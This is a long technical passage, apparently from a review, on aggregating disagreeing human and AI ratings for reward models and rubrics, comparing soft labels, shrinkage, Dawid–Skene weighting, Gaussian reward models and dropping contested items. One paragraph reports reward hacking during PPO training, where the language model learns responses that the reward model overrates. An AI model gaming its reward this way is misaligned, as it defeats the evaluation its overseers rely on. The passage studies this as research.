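With three raters, a soft label can only be 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. A unanimous vote therefore gives the same target as a hard label, even if many people outside the panel would disagree. But over many pairs on which 80% of people prefer A, the soft labels average 0.8, so a model that learns from the pairs' common features should learn a gap of about 1.39, rather than the 4.16 it would learn from unanimous votes alone. A model large enough to memorise individual pairs can instead fit the chance variation in each vote.

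The builder can also train on individual votes. *Same Target, Different Basins* (2026) compares soft labels with two ways of doing this, using images that many people had labelled. One method samples a single rater's vote for each image at the start of every pass through the data, and the other cycles through the votes. Sampling has the same expected loss as a soft label, but both methods did better than soft labels when each image had few votes, and matched them when the full distribution was available. The result is promising for preference datasets, which usually have few votes per pair, but it comes from image classification, which is a different task.

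According to *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025), soft labels improve calibration and reduce overfitting because they are the correct target, which a majority label only approximates. The benefits can be small in practice. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) trained models to detect sexism in Arabic comments, using either soft labels or individual raters' answers, and compared them with models trained on majority labels. None of the 16 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference in macro-F1, an accuracy measure that weights each class equally. The overall match between predictions and raters' answers changed reliably in only five of them.

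The soft-label models were also poor at identifying which comments would divide raters, doing only slightly better than a word-frequency baseline. A builder who needs to flag contested items may therefore need a separate model trained to predict disagreement.

### Weights for criteria

Statisticians combining measurements of the same quantity often weight each one by the inverse of its variance, so that precise measurements count for more. Applying this rule directly to criteria gives odd results. In the basic-income example, the sample variances were 0.5 for citing evidence, 76.8 for taking a clear stance and 0.2 for brevity. Their inverses are 2, 0.013 and 5, so the stance criterion gets only 0.2% of the total weight.

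Brevity gets two and a half times as much weight as evidence because raters gave it almost identical low ratings. Multiplying these weights by the mean ratings makes brevity count half as much as evidence, compared with a fifth when using the mean ratings alone. A criterion that all five raters rated 1 would have a variance of 0 and an infinite weight.

Shrinkage avoids this problem. The builder multiplies each criterion's mean by

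c / (c + s² / n)

where s² is the sample variance of its ratings, n is the number of raters and c is the variance of the true means across criteria. With c = 10 and five raters, evidence and brevity keep at least 99% of their means, while the stance criterion keeps 39%. With 500 raters and the same spread of opinion, it would keep 98%.

Shrinkage corrects for an imprecise mean, so it has little effect when a large panel makes the mean precise, even if people disagree strongly. A builder who thinks a divisive criterion should count for less, however many people have rated it, needs a weight based on s² alone. Choosing that weight is a judgment about how to treat people who disagree, and can't be justified by statistical precision. The full rubrics of Hitzig and colleagues use neither kind of weight, since their weights grow with the number of raters and don't depend directly on the spread.

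### Weights for raters

Builders can also give some raters' votes more weight than others. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) describes majority voting, sometimes with votes weighted by each rater's estimated reliability, as a standard way to produce hard labels. The classic method for estimating reliability is the Dawid–Skene model of 1979. It assumes that each item has one true answer and each rater has their own error rates, and it estimates both from the votes.

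Suppose raters X, Y and Z compare ten pairs. All three agree on four pairs, X and Y outvote Z on four, and X and Y are each outvoted once. A simplified version of the method, with one accuracy per rater and both answers equally likely at the start, works as follows:

1. Treat the majority's choice as the true answer. X and Y are then right on 90% of pairs and Z on 60%.
2. Use these accuracies to calculate how likely each answer is. Where X and Y outvote Z, the odds in favour of their answer are (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.9 / 0.1) × (0.4 / 0.6) = 54, or 98%. Where X and Z outvote Y, the odds are 9 × 1.5 / 9 = 1.5, or 60%.
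3. Recalculate each rater's accuracy, counting each answer as correct with the probability from step 2. X and Y drop to 89% and Z to 52%.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers stop changing. X and Y end at 89% and Z at 50%.

The method now gives Z's vote no weight, because X and Y agreed with each other on eight pairs but Z agreed with each of them on only five, the average for random guessing. Where X and Y disagree, the method gives each answer a 50% chance, whereas a majority vote would have followed Z. The full model estimates separate error rates for each true answer, so it can also detect a rater who is consistently strict.

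Z may have been careless, but the same votes could come from someone who judges carefully by different standards. Suppose three of five raters share one view and two another, everyone votes without mistakes, and the views conflict on 40% of pairs. The majority's choice always matches the three, so the other two appear to be right only 60% of the time. Even if the accuracy of the three is estimated at only 95%, a 3:2 vote gives odds of 19³ / 1.5², or about 3,000 to 1, in favour of the majority's choice. Dawid–Skene therefore gives that choice a probability close to 1, whereas a soft label would record 60% support.

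If the two views conflicted on 60% of pairs, the minority's estimated accuracy would be 40%, and the method would treat their votes for B as evidence for A. These errors arise because the model assumes that raters make independent mistakes about one true answer, so three people who vote alike because they share a value count as three independent confirmations.

### When reliability weights change a ranking

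Bonagiri, Anderias and colleagues (2026), in *STABLEVAL*, use the Dawid–Skene model to compare AI systems. Instead of choosing the most probable answer for each response, they give partial credit in proportion to the probabilities, then average the credit for each system. They compared the resulting rankings with those from majority votes on four datasets rated by people:

| Dataset | Raters | Responses | Agreement between pairs of raters | Systems that changed rank |
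|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, chatbot answers | 65 | 960 | 53.0% | 0 of 6 |
| ConvAbuse, abuse in conversations | 8 | 2,894 | 84.4% | 0 of 2 |
| QAGS, factual accuracy of summaries | 169 | 953 | 77.1% | 0 of 2 |
| MSLR, medical summaries | 2 | 39 | 69.2% | 5 of 6 |

Even on MT-Bench, where raters agreed least, partial credit left all six systems in the same order, though it raised one system's score from 0.478 to 0.622. When Bonagiri and colleagues used random subsets of raters, the ranking varied slightly less with partial credit than with majority votes. The average standard deviation of a system's rank was 0.197 with partial credit and 0.259 with majority votes.

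The treatment of ties mattered more at the top of the MT-Bench ranking. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.847 and 0.840 when a tie earned half a point, but they swapped places when a tie counted as a win.

The changes on MSLR are weak evidence for reliability weights. Each system had only four to eight responses, and the new ranking was less stable than the majority ranking. Two raters are also too few to estimate reliability well. Even the simplified version of Dawid–Skene has to estimate both raters' accuracies from a single agreement rate.

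In simulations where the true answers were known, reliability weights helped most against adversarial raters. When 40% of raters were adversarial, the mean squared error in systems' scores was 0.0084 for majority votes, 0.0055 for partial credit and 0.0035 for Dawid–Skene with a single answer per item. Majority votes still ranked systems correctly 98.8% of the time. Partial credit did not always have a lower error than majority votes, although Bonagiri and colleagues write that it consistently did. With three votes per item, which is common in preference data, its error was 0.0057, compared with 0.0048 for majority votes.

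These results concern rankings of whole systems, where errors on individual responses can average out. A preference model trains on each label, so a method that leaves a ranking unchanged could still alter what the model learns. Every item in the simulations also had a true answer by assumption, so they can't show how the method treats a minority with different values. Bonagiri and colleagues warn that the method could obscure genuine minority views if people apply it with too little data or the wrong assumptions.

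### Predicting a mean and a variance

With soft labels, a Bradley–Terry model learns the same small score gap between two responses whether everyone finds them almost equally good or one of them delights some people and annoys others. This is also true of the methods for ties.

Gaussian reward models try to separate these cases. For each response, they predict a mean r and a standard deviation s, and they treat a rater's opinion of the response as a random draw from a normal distribution with those values. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is

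P(A preferred to B) = Φ((r(A) - r(B)) / √(s(A)² + s(B)²))

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. If the means differ by 1 and both standard deviations are 1, the probability is Φ(0.71), or 76%. If the means differ by 3 and both standard deviations are 3, it is also 76%.

Comparisons alone can't determine the means and variances. Fang and colleagues prove that adding a constant to every mean, or multiplying all means and standard deviations by the same positive number, leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A builder could remove this freedom by fixing the mean and standard deviation of one response. The harder problem is that many datasets have only one pair of responses per prompt. The model must then learn two means and two standard deviations from a single vote share, so it has to rely on similarities between prompts.

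Fang and colleagues add two anchor labels per response, which record whether its quality exceeds a low threshold and a high one. Suppose the thresholds are -1 and 1, and 84% of raters' opinions of a response exceed the low one and 50% exceed the high one. These shares correspond to standard normal z-scores of 1 and 0. The standard deviation s is the distance between the thresholds divided by the difference between the z-scores, so s = 2 / (1 - 0) = 2. The mean r is the low threshold plus s times the first z-score, so r = -1 + 2 × 1 = 1. If 98% of opinions exceeded the low threshold instead, the mean would still be 1 but the standard deviation would be about 1.

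The proof requires the anchor labels to come from the same distribution of opinions as the votes. In a simulation that met this condition, the method recovered both the means and the standard deviations. In the experiments with real responses, the anchor labels came from an AI system, either the 3B version of Skywork-Reward-V2 or a language model acting as a judge (DeepSeek-V4-Pro or DeepSeek-V4-Flash). The researchers set the thresholds at the 25th and 75th percentiles of each system's scores. A single system's score for a response doesn't show how much people disagree about it, so the learned standard deviation may partly measure how hard that system's scores are to predict.

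### Soft and majority labels compared

Fang and colleagues trained reward models on four datasets with several votes per pair. People supplied the votes in MultiPref, HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3, and ten reward models supplied them in PersonalLLM. The researchers counted a tie as half a vote for each response and discarded evenly split pairs, so the training data excluded the most contested pairs.

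The table compares Bradley–Terry models trained on soft and majority labels. Besides RewardBench, it includes PPE-P, a benchmark based on people's choices between chatbot responses. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower is better, and always predicting 50% would give 0.25.

| Training data | Model size | RewardBench accuracy, soft / majority | PPE-P accuracy, soft / majority | PPE-P Brier score, soft / majority |
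|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | 1B | 44.7% / 58.6% | 55.6% / 56.2% | 0.248 / 0.288 |
| MultiPref | 3B | 71.7% / 75.9% | 59.3% / 57.1% | 0.236 / 0.295 |
| MultiPref | 8B | 72.6% / 69.0% | 60.4% / 59.9% | 0.234 / 0.275 |
| HelpSteer2 | 1B | 72.2% / 73.5% | 57.3% / 57.4% | 0.241 / 0.241 |
| HelpSteer2 | 8B | 87.1% / 85.1% | 60.4% / 60.0% | 0.248 / 0.235 |
| HelpSteer3 | 1B | 69.1% / 64.8% | 59.0% / 59.0% | 0.276 / 0.291 |
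| HelpSteer3 | 3B | 79.4% / 77.7% | 60.9% / 60.3% | 0.267 / 0.285 |
| PersonalLLM | 1B | 71.3% / 68.6% | 57.5% / 58.5% | 0.262 / 0.310 |

Neither kind of label consistently gave higher accuracy. Soft labels did better on RewardBench in five of these eight comparisons, and most differences on PPE-P were below one percentage point. For the 3B models trained on MultiPref, the better kind of label differed between the two benchmarks. Soft labels gave higher accuracy on both benchmarks in both 8B comparisons, which may mean that larger models benefit more from them, but two datasets are too few to tell. The results include no measure of variation between training runs, and the 1B soft-label model trained on MultiPref did worse than chance on RewardBench, so some of these differences may reflect unstable training.

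Soft labels had a clearer effect on the predicted probabilities. They gave a better Brier score on PPE-P in six of the eight comparisons and virtually the same score in one. Six of the eight majority-label models did worse than a constant prediction of 50%, compared with three of the soft-label models. The models that did worse still picked the right response more often than not, but they were overconfident. Both benchmarks record only one winner per pair, so these scores show whether the models were overconfident, but not whether they predicted the share of people who preferred each response.

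### Results for Gaussian models

Predicting a variance without anchors brought no consistent benefit. The table shows accuracy on RewardBench for the soft-label Bradley–Terry model, the plain Gaussian model and Gaussian models with anchors from each source:

| Training data | Model size | Bradley–Terry | Gaussian | Skywork anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Pro anchors | DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
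| MultiPref | 1B | 44.7% | 48.1% | 67.0% | 55.6% | 58.6% |
| MultiPref | 3B | 71.7% | 73.2% | 82.1% | 78.4% | 80.4% |
| MultiPref | 8B | 72.6% | 78.3% | 82.9% | 80.7% | 83.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | 1B | 72.2% | 68.7% | 74.9% | 73.5% | 72.7% |
| HelpSteer2 | 8B | 87.1% | 88.2% | 88.0% | 88.8% | 87.6% |
| HelpSteer3 | 1B | 69.1% | 65.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% | 71.5% |
| HelpSteer3 | 3B | 79.4% | 78.7% | 82.7% | 79.9% | 83.8% |
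| PersonalLLM | 1B | 71.3% | 70.6% | 71.7% | 71.7% | 70.3% |

Anchors usually helped, by far the most on MultiPref, which has only about 8,000 pairs. They also improved calibration in many cases. For the 8B model trained on HelpSteer2, anchors lowered the Brier score on PPE-P from 0.247 to between 0.229 and 0.234, but raised accuracy by only about one percentage point. However, after training on MultiPref, the ordinary 3B soft-label model (59.3%) was more accurate than the one with DeepSeek-V4-Flash anchors (58.2%).

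It is unclear how much of the improvement came from modelling variance, because the anchored models had extra information about the quality of each response that the comparison models lacked. The Skywork model that supplied some of the anchors scores 93.1% on RewardBench, far above any of the trained models. A Bradley–Terry model trained on the same extra labels would have been a fairer comparison. However, the anchored models did more than copy their sources, since the 3B model trained on HelpSteer3 with anchors from DeepSeek-V4-Flash reached 83.8%, compared with 81.7% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash itself as a judge.

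Fang and colleagues also used the 3B reward models trained on MultiPref to choose responses and for training. In best-of-N selection, a small language model wrote up to 64 responses to each of 500 prompts, and each reward model picked one response per prompt. A larger reward model, UltraRM-13B, then judged the chosen responses in place of human raters. The anchored models chose the best responses, while soft labels, majority labels and the plain Gaussian model gave similar results.

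The anchored models did even better when they ranked responses by a low quantile of the predicted distribution instead of its mean. Suppose one response has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 2, and another has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Their 10th percentiles are -1.56 and -0.14, so the second response ranks higher despite its lower mean. This is another form of down-weighting, applied when the model scores responses. If the standard deviation reflects disagreement between people, the rule favours responses that few people dislike over ones that many people love.

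During reinforcement learning with PPO, the language model's responses soon got worse when the reward model was a plain Gaussian model or had learned from majority labels. Fang and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a language model learns to produce responses that the reward model overrates. They do not report the same rapid decline for the soft-label model, although it was 4.2 percentage points less accurate on RewardBench than the majority-label model. Pairwise accuracy was therefore a poor guide to which reward model was safer to train against, at least in this one experiment, where another AI model judged the results.

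### Several reward functions instead of one

A single score per response, with or without a variance, can't show that people who disagree about one pair also disagree about others in a consistent way. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) uses a small set of reward functions, each with a weight. The set is pairwise calibrated if, for every pair of responses A and B, the total weight of the functions that score A higher equals the share of people who prefer A. If 60% of people prefer A, one function with weight 0.6 could score A higher and another with weight 0.4 could score B higher, so both views keep their influence without pulling each other's scores towards zero.

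The researchers prove that a set of 1 / (4e) functions, rounded up, is enough for an average squared error of e, however many people there are. If k people are chosen at random and each is given a reward function that matches their preferences, the share of the k functions that prefer A has a variance of p(1 - p) / k, where p is the share of all people who prefer A. This variance is at most 1 / (4k). For an average squared error of 0.01, or typically about 10 percentage points, 25 functions are enough. The proof shows that such a set exists but doesn't give a practical way to find it, because nobody can observe people's full reward functions.

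Halpern and colleagues trained one function at a time. They trained the first to predict vote shares and each later one to predict the remaining error, and they readjusted the weights after every addition. They built sets of eight from Llama 3 8B on MultiPref, HelpSteer2, PersonalLLM and a dataset of Reddit summaries. On held-out prompts, two to four functions were enough to achieve a lower error than any single function could, and improvement slowed after about six. The functions in each set also ranked new responses differently from one another, though less so for Reddit summaries.

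The comparison with a single function is less demanding than it sounds, because it treats that function as always choosing one response outright. On a pair with 60% support for A, such a function has a squared error of at least 0.16, whereas a Bradley–Terry model that predicts a 60% chance for A would have an error of 0. A set is useful because each function can represent a consistent point of view, and a developer can train a separate language model on each one. The developer could then show users several answers, let them pick a model, or pick one for them at random according to the weights. For highly contested subjects, Halpern and colleagues think a neutral answer or a refusal is often safer.

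The functions may not correspond to real groups of people. If raters split 60/40 on each of two pairs, the same people may have formed both majorities, or the majorities may have overlapped only partly. Vote shares without rater identities are consistent with both cases, so a function could combine opinions that no rater holds together.

A function could also represent an extreme view. Halpern and colleagues prove that a developer can remove functions that disagree with people unusually often without losing all calibration, but the guarantee is weak at realistic error levels. Starting from an error of 0.01, one version of the rule removes functions whose disagreement rate is more than 40 percentage points above three times the lowest possible rate. Under the proof, this could remove up to half the total weight and raise the error to as much as 0.36, which is worse than predicting an even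 split for every pair.

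## Where the two rules differ, and experiments that compare them

Dropping a contested criterion and down-weighting it often rank two responses the same way. In the basic-income example, the long response with a clear stance wins 7.6 to 7.2 at full weight, but the brief one without a stance wins 7.2 to 6.0 if the builder drops the stance criterion. If the builder instead multiplies that criterion's mean of 1.6 by w, the long response scores 6 + 1.6w. The two responses tie when w is 0.75, and the brief one wins at any lower value, just as it does when the criterion is dropped. Shrinkage left this criterion with 39% of its mean, so the brief response would win.

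The winner changes when the contested criterion's weight, w, equals d / m, where m is that criterion's mean and d is the lead that the response without the contested quality has on all the other criteria. That response wins at every weight from 0 to 1 if d is larger than m, and the other response wins at every weight in that range if d is negative. The two rules can therefore disagree only about pairs whose scores on the uncontested criteria are fairly close.

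### Real disagreement and error

Whether the rubric should favour the long or the brief response depends on why the raters split. If the ratings reflect what people want, three of the five prefer the long response, so the full-weight rubric predicts 60% of their choices and dropping the contested criterion predicts 40%. If the ratings are pure error and nobody cares about stances, all five prefer the brief response, so dropping the criterion predicts every choice and the full-weight rubric predicts none.

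Suppose the builder thinks the split is real with probability q and pure error with probability 1 - q. The expected accuracy is 0.6q if the criterion keeps its full weight and 0.4q + (1 - q) = 1 - 0.6q if it is dropped. These are equal when q is 0.83, so full weight is better only if the builder is fairly sure that the split is real. The threshold is this high because wrongly keeping the criterion lowers accuracy by 100 percentage points, while wrongly dropping it lowers accuracy by only 20. If four raters had given an 8 and one a -8, keeping the criterion would be better whenever q exceeded 0.63.

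Dropping the criterion is not always the better rule when raters make mistakes, though. If the two dissenters wanted a clear stance but mixed up the ends of the scale, all five people prefer the long response, and dropping the criterion gets every choice wrong. The builder would have to ask the dissenters what they meant to discover the mistake.

Dropping a criterion can also fail when everyone wants it met but some want it more than others. Suppose the five ratings for a clear stance were 10, 10, 10, 2 and 2. Their variance exceeds a threshold of 10, so the rule drops the criterion and the brief response wins. Yet all five raters prefer the long response, because each rated a clear stance higher than brevity.

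### Signed means already reduce contested criteria

Averaging positive and negative ratings already down-weights contested criteria. If a share p of raters give a criterion a rating of s and the rest give it -s, the mean is (2p - 1)s. The criterion keeps 90% of its strength when raters split 95/5, 60% when they split 80/20, 20% when they split 60/40, and none when they split evenly.

The stance criterion has already fallen from 8 to 1.6 in this way, so removing the remaining 1.6 changes the winner only in close comparisons. Applying shrinkage to the mean would reduce it to 0.6, but disagreement would then lower the criterion's influence twice.

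Differences in strength do not have this effect. A criterion rated 10, 10, 10, 2 and 2 has a mean of 6.8, higher than the 6.0 for citing evidence, so dropping it can change many rankings.

### The full and short CoVal rubrics

OpenAI's CoVal dataset, released in January 2026, allows a partial comparison on human data. Hitzig and colleagues showed each participant up to 20 prompts, each with four responses that a language model had written to represent different points of view.

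After participants had rated the ready-made criteria and added their own, language-model classifiers removed unusable ones, such as "+1" and "be neutral and take a position on one side". This left 986 prompts with an average of 15.4 criteria each. CoVal-full keeps all of these criteria, including ones that conflict. The score multiplies each criterion's mean signed rating by the fourth root of its number of raters, so a contested criterion with a mean of 1.6 from sixteen raters contributes 3.2, less than the 4 contributed by a criterion that one participant wrote and rated 4.

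The team made the short version, CoVal-core, by rewording every criterion so that meeting it was desirable, merging those with the same meaning and adjusting their ratings. They then selected up to four compatible, highly rated criteria for each prompt, and about 95% of prompts got four. A response's score is the share of these criteria that it meets.

One prompt came from a manager who wanted to avoid hiring women without being sued. The full rubric includes criteria for both stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgmental tone. The short rubric omits both and keeps less divisive criteria, such as warning about legal penalties. For the basic-income prompt, the short rubric omits the criterion about taking a one-sided stance but still requires thorough pros and cons, so a balanced response keeps an advantage.

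The validation study had 982 participants, 685 from the original study and 297 new. They ranked three responses to each of up to 20 prompts, from a set of 140. One response was the original favourite, and the other two were a language model's rewrites of it. One rewrite incorporated up to three criteria from the rubric, and the other was meant to be generally clearer and more helpful.

For each prompt, the researchers averaged the participants' rankings and calculated how many pairs of responses each rubric put in the same order as this average. They call this share concordance:

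| Responses | CoVal-full | CoVal-core |
|---|---|---|
| New responses in the validation study | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Original responses | 0.61 | 0.58 |

The two rubrics performed almost identically on the new responses. They ordered about 90% of the 420 pairs (three for each of 140 prompts) the same way. Leaving ties aside, they differed on about 42 pairs, of which the short rubric ordered roughly 23 correctly and the full rubric 19. This difference could easily be due to chance.

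The full rubric did slightly better on the original responses. But participants had written and rated the criteria after seeing those responses, so some criteria probably describe features that had just caught their attention. The full rubric keeps more of these criteria, which may explain its lead but may not help it predict preferences for new responses.

Hitzig and colleagues warn against comparing the figures for the new and original responses, because the original ones had a wider range of scores. A narrower range usually makes prediction harder, yet concordance was higher for the new responses, possibly because of how the researchers produced them. Making a response meet a popular criterion raises its rubric score and probably makes people like it more.

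### Why CoVal is not a clean test of dropping

The short rubric differs from the full one in other ways besides lacking contested criteria. The team did not choose criteria by how much raters agreed on them. Rewording and merging criteria can change whether a response meets them. The short rubric also weights all remaining criteria equally, so even uncontested criteria count differently than before. If dropping contested criteria helped and equal weighting hurt, the two effects could have cancelled out.

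Ties also make the rubrics difficult to compare on individual choices. Both rubrics predicted a little over 60% of choices correctly, but these figures exclude pairs with equal scores. A rubric with four equally weighted criteria can give only five scores. If two responses each had an independent 50% chance of meeting each criterion, they would tie 27% of the time. Ties between rewrites of the same response may be even more common. The full rubric has more criteria with unequal weights, so it should produce fewer ties. Its accuracy figure may therefore include close pairs that the short rubric's figure excludes.

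The released ratings would allow a cleaner test that keeps the full rubric's wording and judgments but gives contested criteria zero weight in one version and half their usual weight in another. Both versions would need to predict the same pairs, with a tie counting as half a correct prediction.

Even that test could apply to only some of the criteria, because each written-in criterion has just one rating. If everyone who saw a prompt rated the same six ready-made criteria, about nine of the average prompt's 15.4 criteria had a single rater. Disagreement can't be measured from one rating, so a rule that drops high-variance criteria would keep all nine, even if other raters would have contested them.

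Hitzig and colleagues suggest also using dropping and down-weighting to check whether a result depends on a disputed criterion. In one example, a parent asked for help talking to their child about their beliefs on being gay. GPT-5-Thinking's response met all four criteria in the short rubric, while GPT-5-Chat's met two. One that GPT-5-Chat missed was encouraging the parent to express unconditional love, which some people may not want a chatbot to urge on families. Without that criterion, GPT-5-Thinking still wins, meeting all three remaining criteria to GPT-5-Chat's two. No set of positive weights could reverse this result, because GPT-5-Thinking's response meets every criterion that GPT-5-Chat's does.

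### Dropping pairs with split votes

*CharacterFlywheel* (2026), which describes the development of chatbots that play characters in social conversations, contains a more direct test on human preferences, although it concerns pairs of responses instead of criteria. Three people judged each pair for how engaging the responses were, and the researchers trained reward models on three versions of the data. The first contained only the pairs on which all three raters agreed; the second contained every vote, including conflicting ones; and the third contained every pair once, with the vote of one randomly chosen rater.

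Training on every vote has the same effect on the loss as using soft labels, so the experiment compares dropping contested pairs with a form of down-weighting.

The researchers trained a pointwise model, which scores each response separately, and a pairwise model, which compares the two directly. They tested both on randomly chosen single votes and on pairs with unanimous votes:

| Training data | Pointwise, single votes | Pointwise, unanimous pairs | Pairwise, single votes | Pairwise, unanimous pairs |
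|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training on these pairs | 59.0% | 66.8% | 59.1% | 67.1% |
| Unanimous pairs only | 59.0% | 70.9% | 60.6% | 72.9% |
| Every vote | 58.9% | 70.6% | 61.5% | 72.1% |
| One random vote per pair | 60.2% | 71.0% | 60.7% | 72.5% |

On unanimous test pairs, training raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points for the pointwise model and 5 to 6 for the pairwise one. The choice between the three versions changed accuracy by less than one point. On the unanimous test pairs, dropping contested pairs from training worked slightly better than using every vote, but the pairwise model did slightly better on single votes when trained on every vote. The results include no measure of variation between training runs, so none of these small differences is strong evidence for either rule.

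The contested pairs had little effect on the models' performance. The experiment did not measure calibration, which unanimity filters tend to distort, and the result there may be different.

The unanimity filter is more expensive than the random-vote version because it requires three votes per pair instead of one. A builder with a fixed budget could spend the savings from using random votes on rating more pairs, although the researchers did not test this. They caution that engagement is subjective and that tasks requiring factual precision may still need stricter agreement. For image generation, they kept only data on which raters largely agreed that the image was appropriate and that the instructions for creating it suited the conversation.

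These results are less favourable to dropping than the HelpSteer2 test, in which restoring pairs with a wide spread lowered accuracy by one percentage point. Hard labels on contested pairs cannot fully explain the difference, because the random-vote version also used them and lost no accuracy. The two projects also used different prompts, rating scales and tests.

Some contested pairs may be useful because their responses are close in quality. In *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Gooding and Mansoor (2023) contrast a pair of summaries that split the vote 11 to 11 with a pair on which raters were unanimous, and ask whether high agreement is the right goal for comparison data. If raters mostly agree when one response is clearly better, a model trained only on unanimous pairs will learn mainly about large differences in quality and little about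 small ones.

### An earlier comparison in language tasks

Jamison and Gurevych (2015), in *Noise or additional information*, directly compared dropping items, weighting them and using soft labels, but for language classification rather than preferences. They used existing datasets in which five or ten people had labelled most items. The tasks were to rate political bias in sentences from blogs, check whether words had been correctly shortened to their stems, decide whether one sentence implied another, label the parts of speech in tweets and rate how sad headlines were.

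For soft labels, they made a copy of each item for every label it had received and weighted each copy by the share of raters who chose it. For item weights, they kept only the majority label and gave less weight to items with low agreement. They tested item weights on three of the tasks. The table shows correlations for the two rating tasks and micro-averaged F1, which here equals the share of correct answers, for the others:

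| Task | Single combined label | Mild dropping | Strict dropping | Soft labels | Item weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political bias | 0.236 | 0.231 | 0.140 | 0.223 | – |
| Word stems | 0.797 | 0.796 | – | 0.766 | 0.799 |
| Sentence implication | 0.513 | 0.543 | 0.499 | 0.499 | 0.493 |
| Parts of speech | 0.790 | 0.810 | 0.771 | 0.789 | 0.797 |
| Sadness | 0.446 | 0.453 | 0.326 | 0.450 | – |

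Mild dropping did better than soft labels on all five tasks and better than item weights on two of three. It improved on a single combined label by a statistically significant margin for sentence implication, parts of speech and sadness. In the political-bias task, it raised the score for the most contested sentences from 0.144 to 0.210 but did not improve the score for the task as a whole. Jamison and Gurevych conclude that removing items with low agreement is the best strategy.

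The threshold mattered a great deal. Strict dropping did worse than no dropping on every task where the researchers tried it, because it left too little training data. For sentence implication, the mild threshold kept roughly 570 of 800 pairs, while the strict one kept about 207. When several mild thresholds were possible, the researchers picked the one that worked best on contested items in a separate development set. Soft labels had no comparable setting to tune, so this tuning gave dropping some advantage.

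The test labels also favoured dropping. For four of the tasks, they were the majority's choice or the average rating, so learning how people had split did not improve a model's score. Many of the disagreements were probably errors or hard cases, such as an unclear part of speech, rather than differences in what people wanted. The sadness data contained only 100 headlines, 20 of which counted as highly contested. In the part-of-speech task, each weight applied to a whole tweet, so reducing the influence of one disputed word also reduced that of the words around it.

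These results support mild dropping for small datasets whose items mostly have a right answer. They are weaker evidence about preference models, which start from language models already trained on much more text. Fang and colleagues found that soft labels had no consistent effect on accuracy for preference data either, although they usually improved calibration.

### Dropping and weighting with AI judges

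A newer experiment tests dropping, weighting and a combination of the two, but its raters are AI judges. In *Judging the Judges*, Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model, Qwen3-4B-Base, to answer medical and science questions. The model wrote eight responses to each question. Two AI judges each gave every response one overall rating based on a whole rubric, so the researchers dropped contested responses rather than contested criteria. They measured how well the trained model answered questions, not how well a preference model predicted people's choices.

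The training method, GRPO, compares each response's score with the average for the eight responses. It makes responses with above-average scores more likely and those with lower scores less likely. To drop a response, Liu and colleagues replaced its score with the average score of the responses they kept, so it had no effect on training. They dropped a response when the gap between the judges' ratings exceeded a set share of the largest possible gap. With a threshold of 0.30 on a scale from 1 to 5, this meant a gap of more than 1.2 points.

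Their weights depend on each judge's confidence in its own rating. The researchers read the probability that a judge assigned to each number from 1 to 5 and calculated the average and variance of this distribution. The judge's weight is 1 / (1 + variance). Suppose one judge is certain of a 4, while another assigns equal probabilities to 2 and 4. The first has a weight of 1. The second has an average of 3, a variance of 1 and a weight of 0.5. The combined rating is (1 × 4 + 0.5 × 3) / 1.5 = 3.67, compared with 3.5 for a plain average.

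This differs from down-weighting contested responses. If one judge is certain of a 5 and the other is certain of a 1, both have a weight of 1 and the result is still the plain average, 3. To down-weight the response, the researchers would have had to reduce its effect on training as the gap between the judges' scores grew.

The table shows average scores on the English part of HealthBench, graded by GPT-4o-mini:

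| Judges | Method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Plain average | 0.307 |
| Gemini and DeepSeek | Dropping | 0.347 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Dropping | 0.295 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Confidence weighting | 0.330 |
| DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini | Both | 0.364 |

The untrained model scored 0.257. With a single judge, the scores were 0.296 for Gemini, 0.338 for DeepSeek and 0.339 for GPT-4o-mini. A plain average of two judges was therefore no better than the stronger judge alone. Dropping and weighting together gave the best result.

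Liu and colleagues describe dropping as the mechanism with the largest effect. This holds in the experiments they highlight, where it added 4.0 percentage points to a plain average and 3.4 to confidence weighting. But with DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini as judges, dropping alone scored lower than weighting alone, and adding weighting to dropping raised the score by 6.9 points. The effect of dropping alone is unknown for these two judges because there is no plain-average result to compare it with.

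The benefit of weighting is also hard to isolate because the weighted method uses fractional ratings such as 3.67, while the unweighted one uses whole numbers. Finer ratings could help training even if both judges had equal weight, and no reported run averaged fractional ratings equally.

A separate experiment better isolates the effect of dropping. It took scores only from GPT-4o-mini and used DeepSeek's ratings only to identify contested responses. Dropping those responses raised the HealthBench score from 0.339 to 0.342. This difference is well within the margin of error, so most of the improvement in the main results may depend on how dropping interacts with a particular way of combining scores.

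### How reliable the improvement is

The researchers tried several thresholds. The percentages in brackets show how many responses each one dropped:

| Threshold | Gemini and DeepSeek, HealthBench | DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, HealthBench | DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini, GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dropping | 0.314 | 0.331 | 0.349 |
| 0.15 | 0.251 (14%) | – | – |
| 0.25 | 0.301 (9%) | 0.235 | – |
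| 0.30 | 0.330 (5%) | 0.365 | 0.362 (29%) |
| 0.35 | 0.273 (2%) | 0.337 | – |
| 0.40 | – | – | 0.380 (24%) |
| 0.45 | – | – | 0.356 (25%) |
| 0.50 | – | – | 0.374 (12%) |

Liu and colleagues conclude that builders should drop only responses with strong disagreement, because stricter filtering removes too much useful data. Some of the results are hard to explain by a loss of useful data. With Gemini and DeepSeek, dropping 2% of responses lowered the score by four points, while dropping 5% raised it by almost two.

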